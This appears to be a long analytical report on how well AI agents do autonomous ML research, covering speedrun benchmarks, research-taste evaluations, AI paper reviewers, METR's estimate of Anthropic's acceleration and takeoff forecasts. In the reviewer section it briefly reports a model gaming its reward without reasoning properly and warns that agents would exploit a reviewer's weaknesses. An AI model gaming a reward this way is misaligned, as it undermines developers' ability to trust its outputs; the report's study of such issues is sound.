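Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) shows the clearest differences between models. The AI company ran 18 models a total of 153 times on the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy in as few steps as possible. The agents could change the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the model's weights during training. They started from a method that needed 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600.

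Each agent had eight H200 processors and no internet access. To claim a record, it had to train the model eight times and beat the target on average by a margin that luck alone would produce about once in a thousand tries. Prime Intellect started at least three runs for most models and continued only the most promising.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Share of the gap to the human record closed | Length of best run |
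|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8% | 1.1 days |

Two runs of the same model differed by about 54 steps after 24 hours. Opus 5's 135-step lead over Opus 4.8 is therefore probably real, while Fable 5's 35-step lead over Opus 5 at that point could be chance. The scaffold seems to have mattered less than the model. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, finished 44 steps lower in Prime Intellect's scaffold than in its own, a difference that could also be chance.

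Almost every model found the same winning ideas, so the stronger and weaker models differed mostly in how they handled failed experiments. The weaker models dropped whole families of ideas after one bad run and treated their own bugs as evidence that an idea didn't work. Grok 4.5 lost a useful technique twice this way. The agent on the TabPFN project also rejected six approaches on thin evidence.

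The stronger models repeated borderline experiments and retried failed ideas after changing the rest of the recipe. Opus 5 set a record by retuning a setting it had previously given up on, and a late retest by Fable 5 saved 31 steps. When single changes stopped helping, Fable 5 tried pairs of changes that made the result worse individually but improved it together.

This is the best evidence that backtracking improves from one model generation to the next, but it covers only part of the skill. The agents always knew what they were trying to improve and how well each attempt had worked, and they never had to decide that the goal was wrong.

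Instructions may also expose or hide a weakness in how agents handle noisy results. In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn found that Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, whereas the best human experts measured the noise first and ignored gains smaller than it. In the speedrun, where the rulebook discussed the noise and a record needed eight runs, agents measured the noise themselves in 62 of about 100 runs.

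### Letting the scaffold backtrack

When a task has a score, a scaffold can handle much of the backtracking. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025) treats a research agent as a search through a tree of programs. The model writes several first drafts, fixes bugs and improves promising versions. A search algorithm picks which earlier version to work on next, so the model never has to recognize that its current approach has failed.

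The search only helps if the drafts differ. *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé et al., 2025) examined 11,000 runs on MLE-bench, a set of 75 past data-science competitions. Agents with more varied opening ideas won more medals. To test whether variety was the cause, the researchers told agents running on DeepSeek R1 to propose similar ideas. The share of attempts that won a medal fell by 6.9 percentage points in one scaffold and 8.4 in another.

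This result shows that reducing variety hurts, but not that adding more would help. It also concerns only the first five ideas, and the agents in the shadow evaluations did fairly well at that stage. Still, variety depends a lot on the scaffold. With the same model, 70% of the opening ideas fell into two types of method under one scaffold, while a similar share was spread over four types under another.

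*FML-bench* (2025) similarly found that, with the model held fixed, scaffolds that explored more widely tended to do better on research tasks. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding scaffold, averaged 8.75 on the benchmark's measure of variety, compared with about 24 for two scaffolds built for research. Some of the narrowness that Fei and colleagues catalogued may therefore come from Claude Code, which they used for six of their eight combinations.

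Open-ended projects lack the scores that search algorithms use to choose the next step. A scaffold could still force a fresh start every day by using a subagent that hasn't been shown the failed attempts. The agent would no longer have to backtrack on its own, but after a week the company would have several directions to choose between. This would be progress only if AI reviewers were good enough to make that choice.

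### Do agents have new ideas?

None of Prime Intellect's 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. The company was surprised and couldn't tell whether the cause was the contest or a real limit of the models.

In Prime Intellect's earlier experiment, *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), two agents made about 10,000 training runs over two weeks in the spring. The better one reached 2,930 steps, beating the human baseline of 2,990 at the time. Prime Intellect later suspected that these agents had focused too much on existing human entries. Cutting off internet access made the August agents slightly more creative, but almost all of them still arrived at the same ideas.

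Jaffe and Sherburn looked for novelty more systematically. An AI judge with web access compared 540 of the models' final submissions with the literature and found no invented components. About 1,600 other experiments from the best runs contained none either. But the human experts also invented nothing. Of their submissions, 20% followed known recipes, 72% combined published methods and 8% modified a published method. A 40-hour project on one processor may not require invention, so this is weak evidence of a gap between models and people.

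Models seem to be attempting harder changes more often. Before GPT-5.6 Sol, at most one in 30 submissions from any model modified a published component, and such submissions have since become more common.

Scaffolds and extra computation can improve the ideas that agents start with. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), where human experts compare research ideas side by side, a scaffold running on DeepSeek V3.2 ranked above the model alone and used seven times as many tokens. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) introduces an agent that develops a proposal over several rounds by editing a graph of concepts from earlier papers. Its proposals beat those of other AI methods on two benchmarks that test ideas by carrying them out.

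However, the agents in the shadow evaluations didn't fail because of their opening ideas. A fairer test of creativity would give an agent a failed project, including its data and reviews, and ask it to propose the next experiment.

### Training research taste

Developers can score only part of research taste quickly. When the problem is fixed in advance, a program can measure how much progress an agent makes per experiment. TasteVal found rapid growth in this part.

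Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much this depends on having a clear target by hiding the scoring method on four of the eight tasks. The agents received only a description of the goal and had to build their own tests. Both models lost a little more than half of their measured taste, with Opus 5.0's compute multiplier falling from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.057.

Between the two models, the multiplier rose eightfold with the score visible and more than ninefold with it hidden. If this held generally, missing scores would lower taste but not slow its growth, so the failure would delay takeoff without changing $m$. Four tasks and two models are too few to establish that, and even the halving isn't statistically significant. The hidden-score tasks also still had a definite right answer, unlike much open-ended research.

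TasteVal's results on predicting experiments are less encouraging. A researcher who can predict how an experiment will turn out doesn't need to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from earlier runs. Since GPT-4 Turbo, models have closed half the gap between the accuracy of a naive guess and the best accuracy that random variation allows. On the current trend, they would not close 90% of the gap until October 2030.

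Developers could speed this up by training models on it directly. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, collected 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, with all results removed from the descriptions. The task was to predict which idea had scored higher on a given benchmark. A small model with 8 billion parameters got 77.1% right after training on such pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without that training. The right training examples seem to have mattered more than model size.

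Other experiments support the same conclusion. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of ideas and included 35 unpublished ideas in its tests, so that the results couldn't have been in the model's training data. *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) used reinforcement learning to improve a small model that only suggested ideas to a coding agent. Training on ten competitions raised the average score on 51 others from 53.2 to 58.4.

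These gains may not carry over to choosing a research direction. Ideas usually reach a leaderboard only if they worked well enough for someone to publish them, so the training pairs contain few real dead ends. AI companies have better data because their records include failed experiments. But even those records only show which idea scored higher, and the company may have measured the wrong thing.

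Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, tested how well models choose research directions. They showed eight models the goal and results of a recent paper with two possible next steps, one from the paper's authors and one borrowed from a similar paper. Each model saw 80 such pairs in both orders. The models chose the authors' next step in both orders for 45% to 67.5% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing. They changed their answer when the order changed for 12.5% to 28.7% of pairs.

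It isn't clear what a good score would be. Ten people answered some of the same questions and picked the authors' direction 61% of the time. They saw each pair only once, so guessing would have scored 50%. Always choosing the option more similar to the paper would have matched the authors in 80% of cases, and following that rule takes little, if any, taste. The authors' plans also may not have been the better ones.

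The models often disagreed with the authors in the same way. On 24 of the 80 pairs, at least four models consistently preferred the borrowed direction. If that preference is a mistake, taking a vote among several models won't correct it.

Trehan and Chopra point out that citations and acceptance decisions are poor substitutes for a score, because they arrive late and partly reflect how well known a laboratory is. Reinforcement learning is impractical when it takes years to find out whether a problem was worth solving. This affects forecasts that rely on TasteVal. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that putting TasteVal's recent trend into the AI Futures Project's model raises the chance of a taste-only singularity from 51% to 88%, but they warn that 88% is an upper bound if the choice of problems improves more slowly than that trend.

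### Could an AI reviewer supply the score?

Checking an answer is often easier than producing one. If AI reviewers could recognise good research before agents could do it, a company could train agents on the reviewers' verdicts. Kirgis and colleagues see signs of such a generator-verifier gap, because the agents' own reviewers rejected the same papers the experts did and raised many of the same objections.

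A program that prints "Reject" for every paper would have made the same decisions. It would be useless for training, because reinforcement learning strengthens the attempts that score better than others, and this program would give every attempt the same score.

The scores don't rule this out. On the TabPFN project, Kirgis and colleagues recorded ten reviews in a row that gave the paper 4 out of 10. The personas paper got a 3 and then three 4s. The experts thought the personas paper was better, but the AI reviewers ended up giving both a 4. Perhaps none of the revisions helped, or perhaps the reviewers couldn't tell when one did.

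The written comments are better evidence, because a reviewer could reject every draft without noticing that the traits were hand-picked or that six failed signals prove little. But the reviewers listed 9 to 20 weaknesses per draft, and a list that long is likely to include the important ones. Kirgis and colleagues also found in earlier work that leading models are succeeding at tasks more often but are still poor at telling whether they have succeeded.

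More rounds of review probably wouldn't have helped much. The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) cites a study of AI-generated ideas in which three rounds of critique and revision were often enough, with diminishing returns after that.

To test whether a reviewer can tell good papers from bad or just rejects everything, researchers could show it pairs of papers on the same question, one that experts consider good and one they consider bad, and ask which paper in each pair is better. The reviewer would have to choose one, and if it guessed, it would get at least 15 of 20 pairs right only about 2% of the time.

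Shadow evaluations produce such pairs, because each has a human paper and an agent's paper on the same question. But a reviewer might pass the test by recognising AI writing, so some pairs should consist of two human papers or two AI papers. The papers must also be newer than the reviewer's training data. The experts should clearly agree on which paper is better, since about half the papers NeurIPS accepted would have been rejected by another committee.

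Researchers could also take a good paper, replace its real data with a few hand-picked examples, and check whether the reviewer's score falls. Poor choice of data was one of the experts' main objections, and agents can't learn to choose data well from a reviewer whose score doesn't fall.

A reviewer that passed these tests would be useful for choosing among finished papers, but training agents on its verdicts would demand more of it, because the agents would learn to exploit any weakness it has. Mule and colleagues had this problem even with objective labels. When they started with reinforcement learning alone, their model found ways to earn the reward without reasoning properly, so they had to train it on written examples first. Researchers would therefore have to repeat the tests on papers by agents that had trained against the reviewer.

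METR found that models are worse than people at scoring arguments, which is a reason to expect mediocre results for now. A good result would shift the forecast a lot, because developers could then train models to judge the bar for research.

### How likely is each failure to fade?

Each percentage below is a rough judgement of the chance that, by the end of 2027, the given failure will no longer be a common reason why the best agents' research projects fail. The table lists backtracking and taste separately for work with and without a score because the evidence for the two kinds of work differs so much.

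| Failure | Main evidence | Chance that it fades | What would change the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction drift | OpenAI's long-text retrieval errors fell sevenfold in one generation, and scaffolds can repeat or enforce rules | Very likely (90%) | Agents that keep breaking rules still present in the text they are reading |
| Poor resource awareness | Restarts prevent early stopping, and newer models improve more often late in a run, but GPT-5.6 Sol overspent | Likely (80%) | Agents that waste their budgets even with separate limits for exploring, scaling up and writing |
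| Poor backtracking, with a score | Stronger models in Prime Intellect's runs returned to old failures, and search algorithms can do it for them | Very likely (90%) | No further gains on longer tasks with larger experiments |
| Poor backtracking, without a score | The GPT-5.6 Sol rerun repeated most of the failures, but nobody forced the agents to start afresh | About even (50%) | Fresh subagents that find better directions, or that repeat the old ones |
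| Weak taste in choosing experiments | Jaffe and Sherburn found fast growth, and small models learned to predict which ideas work | Likely (75%) | A larger loss in newer models when the score is hidden |
| Misjudging the bar for good research | AI reviewers found real flaws but gave nearly every draft the same score | Slightly unlikely (45%) | A reviewer that reliably picks the better of two papers and still does so after agents train against it |
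| Uncreative response to setbacks | More reasoning and a newer model didn't fix it, and neither of the large experiments found an invented method | Unlikely (35%) | Agents that rescue failed projects when given the data and reviews |
| Weak taste in choosing problems | Models often share the same preferences, and the true answer takes years to arrive | Unlikely (30%) | A quick measure that predicts which problems turn out to matter |

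## Working backwards from measured acceleration

A forecaster can measure how fast a company's models are improving and infer how much AI must be helping, rather than building a forecast up from the agents' failures. The measured pace already reflects any slowdown the failures cause, so the forecaster doesn't need to subtract it. Since November 2026, forecasters have had such a measurement for one company.

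### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR published its assessment on 5 November. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary by Bot Mutiny, reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free model usage.

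The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. After October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The true uncertainty is wider than the interval. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. Under other assumptions about how difficulty varies across tasks, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

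When METR included models from all developers, the estimate dropped to 1.4. METR offers two explanations. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would be a reason to trust the Anthropic-only estimate.

METR concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised if the true factor were 1.3 or 3. The team wasn't unanimous, and the conclusion relies on more than the index. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. It said the information could help other developers accelerate. That may well be true, but the redactions leave outsiders relying on METR's judgement.

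Anthropic's own figures are similar. Its public risk report in August put the acceleration below a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version had a central estimate just under two, which the company thought was more likely to be too high than too low, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The agreement between the two organisations adds less confidence because they used the same data.

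AI's share of the acceleration is the least certain number. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025. Anthropic's staff had no consensus, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

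Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that doubling the pace of progress requires a labour uplift of about tenfold. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

The estimate starts from compute's share of progress. Since training compute hasn't sped up, better algorithms have to supply the whole gain. If they used to account for two thirds of progress, they must now improve 2.5 times as fast:

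$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times2.5+\tfrac{1}{3}\times1=2.$$

If they used to account for half, they must improve 3 times as fast. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 reasonable, and widens the range to 2 to 3 because both the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Cotra then assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally in finding better algorithms. Research speed therefore rises with the square root of labour uplift, so speeding up research by a factor of 2 to 3 requires a labour uplift of 4 to 9. The equation uses a speedup of 2.5, which requires an uplift of 6.25.

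The last assumption is that ideas get harder to find. Hiring and compute growth were enough to offset this at the old pace. At the new pace, researchers use up the easy ideas faster while the staff grows no faster than before, so AI has to make up the difference. Cotra guesses that after several months at the new pace, the uplift has to be about 10.

Numbers from the takeoff models give a similar answer. Suppose software efficiency used to grow fivefold a year, as in METR's simpler model, and $\beta$ is 0.315, Lifland's central value. After four months at 2.5 times the old pace, software efficiency is $5^{0.5}\approx2.2$ times as high as on the old trend. Keeping up the pace then takes $2.2^{0.315}\approx1.29$ times as much research effort, which means 1.66 times as much labour, so the required uplift rises from 6.25 to 10.4. After a full year it would be 29. AI therefore has to keep getting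 more useful even to hold a doubled pace steady.

The result depends heavily on the equal weights. The table shows how it changes as the weight on labour varies across the range Redwood Research considers plausible, with everything else unchanged.

| Weight on labour | Uplift needed to double progress | Uplift needed after four months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 5.3 |
| 0.55 | 5.3 | 8.4 |
| 0.5 (Cotra) | 6.3 | 10.4 |
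| 0.3 | 21 | 49 |

The measured pace matters about as much. With equal weights and no allowance for ideas getting harder to find, a 1.3-fold speed-up in progress requires an uplift of 2.1, while a 3-fold speed-up requires 16. METR wouldn't be surprised by either speed-up, so its assessment is compatible with anything from AI helping modestly to AI transforming how the company works.

Cotra points out that Anthropic's staff also report an uplift of about 12, based on informal Slack polls in which employees voted with emoji on how much faster the best internal model made their work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already given little weight to a staff survey because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. In its own May survey, METR (2026) asked about speed and value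 separately, since extra low-value work inflates the speed figure. So the match between 10 and 12 could easily be a coincidence.

### An estimate from code output

In July, Kwa (2026) had tried a different route, asking what the eightfold rise in code per Anthropic engineer implied about labour uplift. Suppose researchers used to spend a share $c$ of their time coding, AI multiplies their code output by $M$, and it helps with nothing else. In the simplest model, the labour uplift is

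$$U=M^{c}=8^{0.5}\approx2.83$$

if coding took half their time.

The estimated uplift hardly depends on how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work, such as thinking and running experiments. Over a wide range of assumptions, it stays between 2.75 and 2.91. If extra code is a poor substitute, researchers will move their time to other work, so their code output can only have risen eightfold if AI made coding much faster. If it is a good substitute, they will spend most of the day coding, and a smaller gain per hour is enough. The uplift's stability is partly luck, because it is greatest when code output has risen about 7.4-fold, which is close to eightfold.

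Code quality is a bigger problem. If AI speeds up low-stakes code more than important code, the estimated uplift falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI also writes longer code. In a METR experiment from early 2025, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, although this estimate was very imprecise because there were only ten developers. Correcting for length as well lowers the uplift to about 2. Some of the extra code may also be barely useful, like the project visualisers that METR staff now build because they take so little effort. Kwa settled on a central estimate of about 2.5 and noted that some colleagues at METR disagreed.

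With Redwood Research's weights, an uplift of 2.5 speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.4, which is inside METR's range but well below two. Part of the gap could be real growth between spring and October, since code output per person had risen from 5.8 to 8 times the baseline in one quarter.

Cotra's estimate of a tenfold uplift is harder to reconcile with Kwa's model. If AI helped only with coding, code output would have to rise a hundredfold. If code output stayed at eight times the baseline, researchers would have to do everything else 12.5 times as fast. So the estimate probably requires AI to help a lot with reading, analysis and planning as well as with code. That would be surprising if agents are as bad at research decisions as the shadow evaluations suggest, whereas an uplift of 2.5 is easy to explain with engineering alone.

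Redwood Research's guess for the spring was lower still, at about 1.55. The same weights turn that into a progress speed-up of only 1.2.

### How forecasters responded

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts on 10 November, five days after METR's assessment. Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Crediting AI with 80% of a doubling, on a log scale, gives about the same factor ($2^{0.8}\approx1.74$).

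The forecasters had not expected so large a speed-up. In August, even Kokotajlo, who had the most aggressive settings, gave less than a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026. His median date for SAR was around the end of 2028. Other forecasts had also been too low. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

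All members of the AI Futures team now think SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. They call this Top-Expert-Dominating AI, meaning AI that is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks. Their methods give somewhat different dates for SAR.

| Method | Date for SAR |
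|---|---|
| Extending AI's research taste at the recent pace of progress | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the labour uplift that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending the growth in uplift per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

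These dates all rely on METR's assessment or on Anthropic's own reports, so an error in either source would shift several of them together.

The February date also depends on which simulations the developers keep. They discard every simulation that doesn't match the measured speed-up, which is more than 96% of them with Kokotajlo's settings. In the typical remaining simulation, AI's research taste already matched the median human researcher's in September 2026. This may be right for problems with a clear score, where TasteVal found rapid growth. But if Anthropic's speed-up came mostly from engineering, the remaining simulations overstate AI's taste, and SAR will arrive later than they predict.

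When the developers also require a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, SAR comes later, because runs that fit both figures tend to grow more slowly than runs that fit only the November one. Even so, with Cotra's weights, and ignoring that ideas get harder to find, the labour uplift would have risen from 1.7 to 4.2 in six months. The uplift minus one would then have doubled about every 2.7 months, compared with the five months Kokotajlo had assumed.

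The disagreement is much larger with the experts and superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record) whom the Forecasting Research Institute polled in April and May. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports their dates for AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

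The panel's milestone is far broader than SAR, which concerns research at a single AI company, so an AI could meet the definition of SAR and still be a mediocre lawyer. But this difference doesn't explain the whole gap, because Top-Expert-Dominating AI is about as broad as the panel's milestone and sets a higher standard of performance. The panel also answered months before METR's assessment, and its members might give earlier dates now, but that alone seems unlikely to bring the median forward by twenty years. The panel presumably expected much less feedback from AI research to other skills than the AI Futures team does.

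### How can progress double if agents fail at research?

Suppose METR is roughly right. At first glance, an agent whose own research earns a "Strong Reject" should not be able to double a leading company's rate of progress.

One explanation is that people supply the judgement. A researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more. The researcher still chooses what to try, so an agent's poor research taste does little harm. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although staff described "signs of life". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly reports that Claude can match skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain when it has to choose the goals.

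If this is the whole explanation, the acceleration should soon level off. If judgement is a fifth of researchers' work and stays at human speed, Amdahl's law caps labour uplift at 5. With Redwood Research's weights, that limits the speed-up in progress to 1.95 times, which is about METR's estimate for Anthropic today. If judgement is a tenth of the work, the limit is 2.7 times. Extra experiments may partly replace judgement and raise these limits, but a sustained speed-up of four or five times would be good evidence that AI had started to supply judgement too. Until then, the agents' failures would have little visible effect on progress but would largely determine when SAR arrives.

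Verifiable work alone could also account for the measured acceleration. AECI consists of benchmarks, and METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks. A company can raise its scores by making training code more efficient, building more practice tasks for reinforcement learning and tuning methods against a measured target. Prime Intellect's contest showed that agents are good at much of this work.

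In that case, takeoff depends on how much verifiable work remains. If there is a lot, algorithms could keep improving quickly for years even while agents still wrote bad papers. Otherwise, the current acceleration is temporary. If this explanation is right, rather than the previous one, the stages of model training where checking is fast should have sped up most, but METR's public report doesn't break the acceleration down by stage.

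The models used inside the company may fail less often. The shadow evaluations used public models, while Anthropic's staff have access to unreleased ones. Staff can also spend much more on model usage. Udinmwen reports that some researchers at OpenAI spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents, over a hundred times the daily model usage of the agents in the shadow evaluations.

This is the least convincing explanation. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), on LessWrong, looked at two unreleased models that METR dated to the same days as public ones. The unreleased models were only 1.6 to 1.7 points ahead, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate of 29 points a year. METR's finding about autonomous contributions also applies to the models inside Anthropic. It isn't clear that more money would have helped the agents in the shadow evaluations, since they left more than half of their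 model budgets unspent. If internal models did have much better judgement, SAR would be closer than any public test suggests, and outsiders would learn about it late.

The remaining possibility is that the measurement overstates the acceleration. Anthropic may have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make normal progress afterwards look fast. Its benchmarks are also close to saturated, so small differences on the hardest remaining tasks strongly affect the scores.

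The acceleration may be real but have a cause other than coding agents. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist (2024) recently pointed out that OpenAI's models had a similar break in their trend. Their scores started rising about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Nobody credited coding agents for that, because the agents of the time weren't good enough. Anthropic's models had no such break until late 2025. Each company has sped up about twofold once, so Anthropic may just have got the same benefit from this training later.

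Epoch AI similarly found that reasoning models seemed to be behind the acceleration it measured, so a new training method can evidently produce a jump of this size without much help from AI. This is a serious objection to attributing the late-2025 break to AI, and METR partly agrees with it. It's a weaker objection to the claim that AI is now sustaining the faster pace, because the benefit of a new training method might have started to fade by October 2026. But the evidence that AI is sustaining the pace is mostly redacted.

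The shape of the trend is also uncertain. dprkay fitted the data quite well with a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, its larger type of model, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. METR's data on newer unreleased models make a jump alone look unlikely, but a jump combined with a smaller acceleration is still possible. With Cotra's weights, and before allowing for ideas getting harder to find, a speed-up of 1.63 requires a labour uplift of 3.8 instead of 6.25. A speed-up of 1.4, the estimate with all developers included, requires only 2.6, which is close to Kwa's figure.

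Naam's evidence that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real research comes from OpenAI and Google, so it can't show whether Anthropic is progressing faster than before. Naam acknowledges that Anthropic may be ahead. But AECI is based on benchmarks too, so it has the same weakness. If models are improving faster on benchmarks than at the work of AI researchers, a doubling in the index speeds up research less than the forecasts assume.

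If the measurement is much too high, most of the puzzle disappears, along with most of the reason for moving SAR to 2027. A true speed-up of around 1.5x, with people supplying the judgement and agents doing the engineering, would fit nearly all the public evidence. It would also be larger than most forecasters expected at the start of the year.

### No bottleneck so far

Forecasters also need to know whether the acceleration will continue. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't see which bottlenecks METR examined or what it found.

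Even a thorough search could easily miss a bottleneck, because bottlenecks have little effect until the other inputs have grown a lot. Suppose AI makes labour four times as productive while experiment compute stays fixed, with equal weights on the two. With no ceiling on the speed-up, research on algorithms goes 2.0 times as fast. A ceiling of 32 times reduces that to 1.9, and a ceiling of 5.7 times reduces it to 1.8. METR's estimates aren't nearly precise enough to tell these cases apart, although the speed-up could grow without limit in the first and could never exceed 5.7 times in the last.

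The measurement is evidence against the strictest limits. For progress to double, algorithms must improve 2.5 times as fast, which would be impossible if compute and labour were such poor substitutes that fixed compute capped research at twice its old speed. A bottleneck in human judgement is harder to rule out, because people can for now supply the judgement that agents lack. The shortage would appear only once agents generated more decisions than the staff could make.
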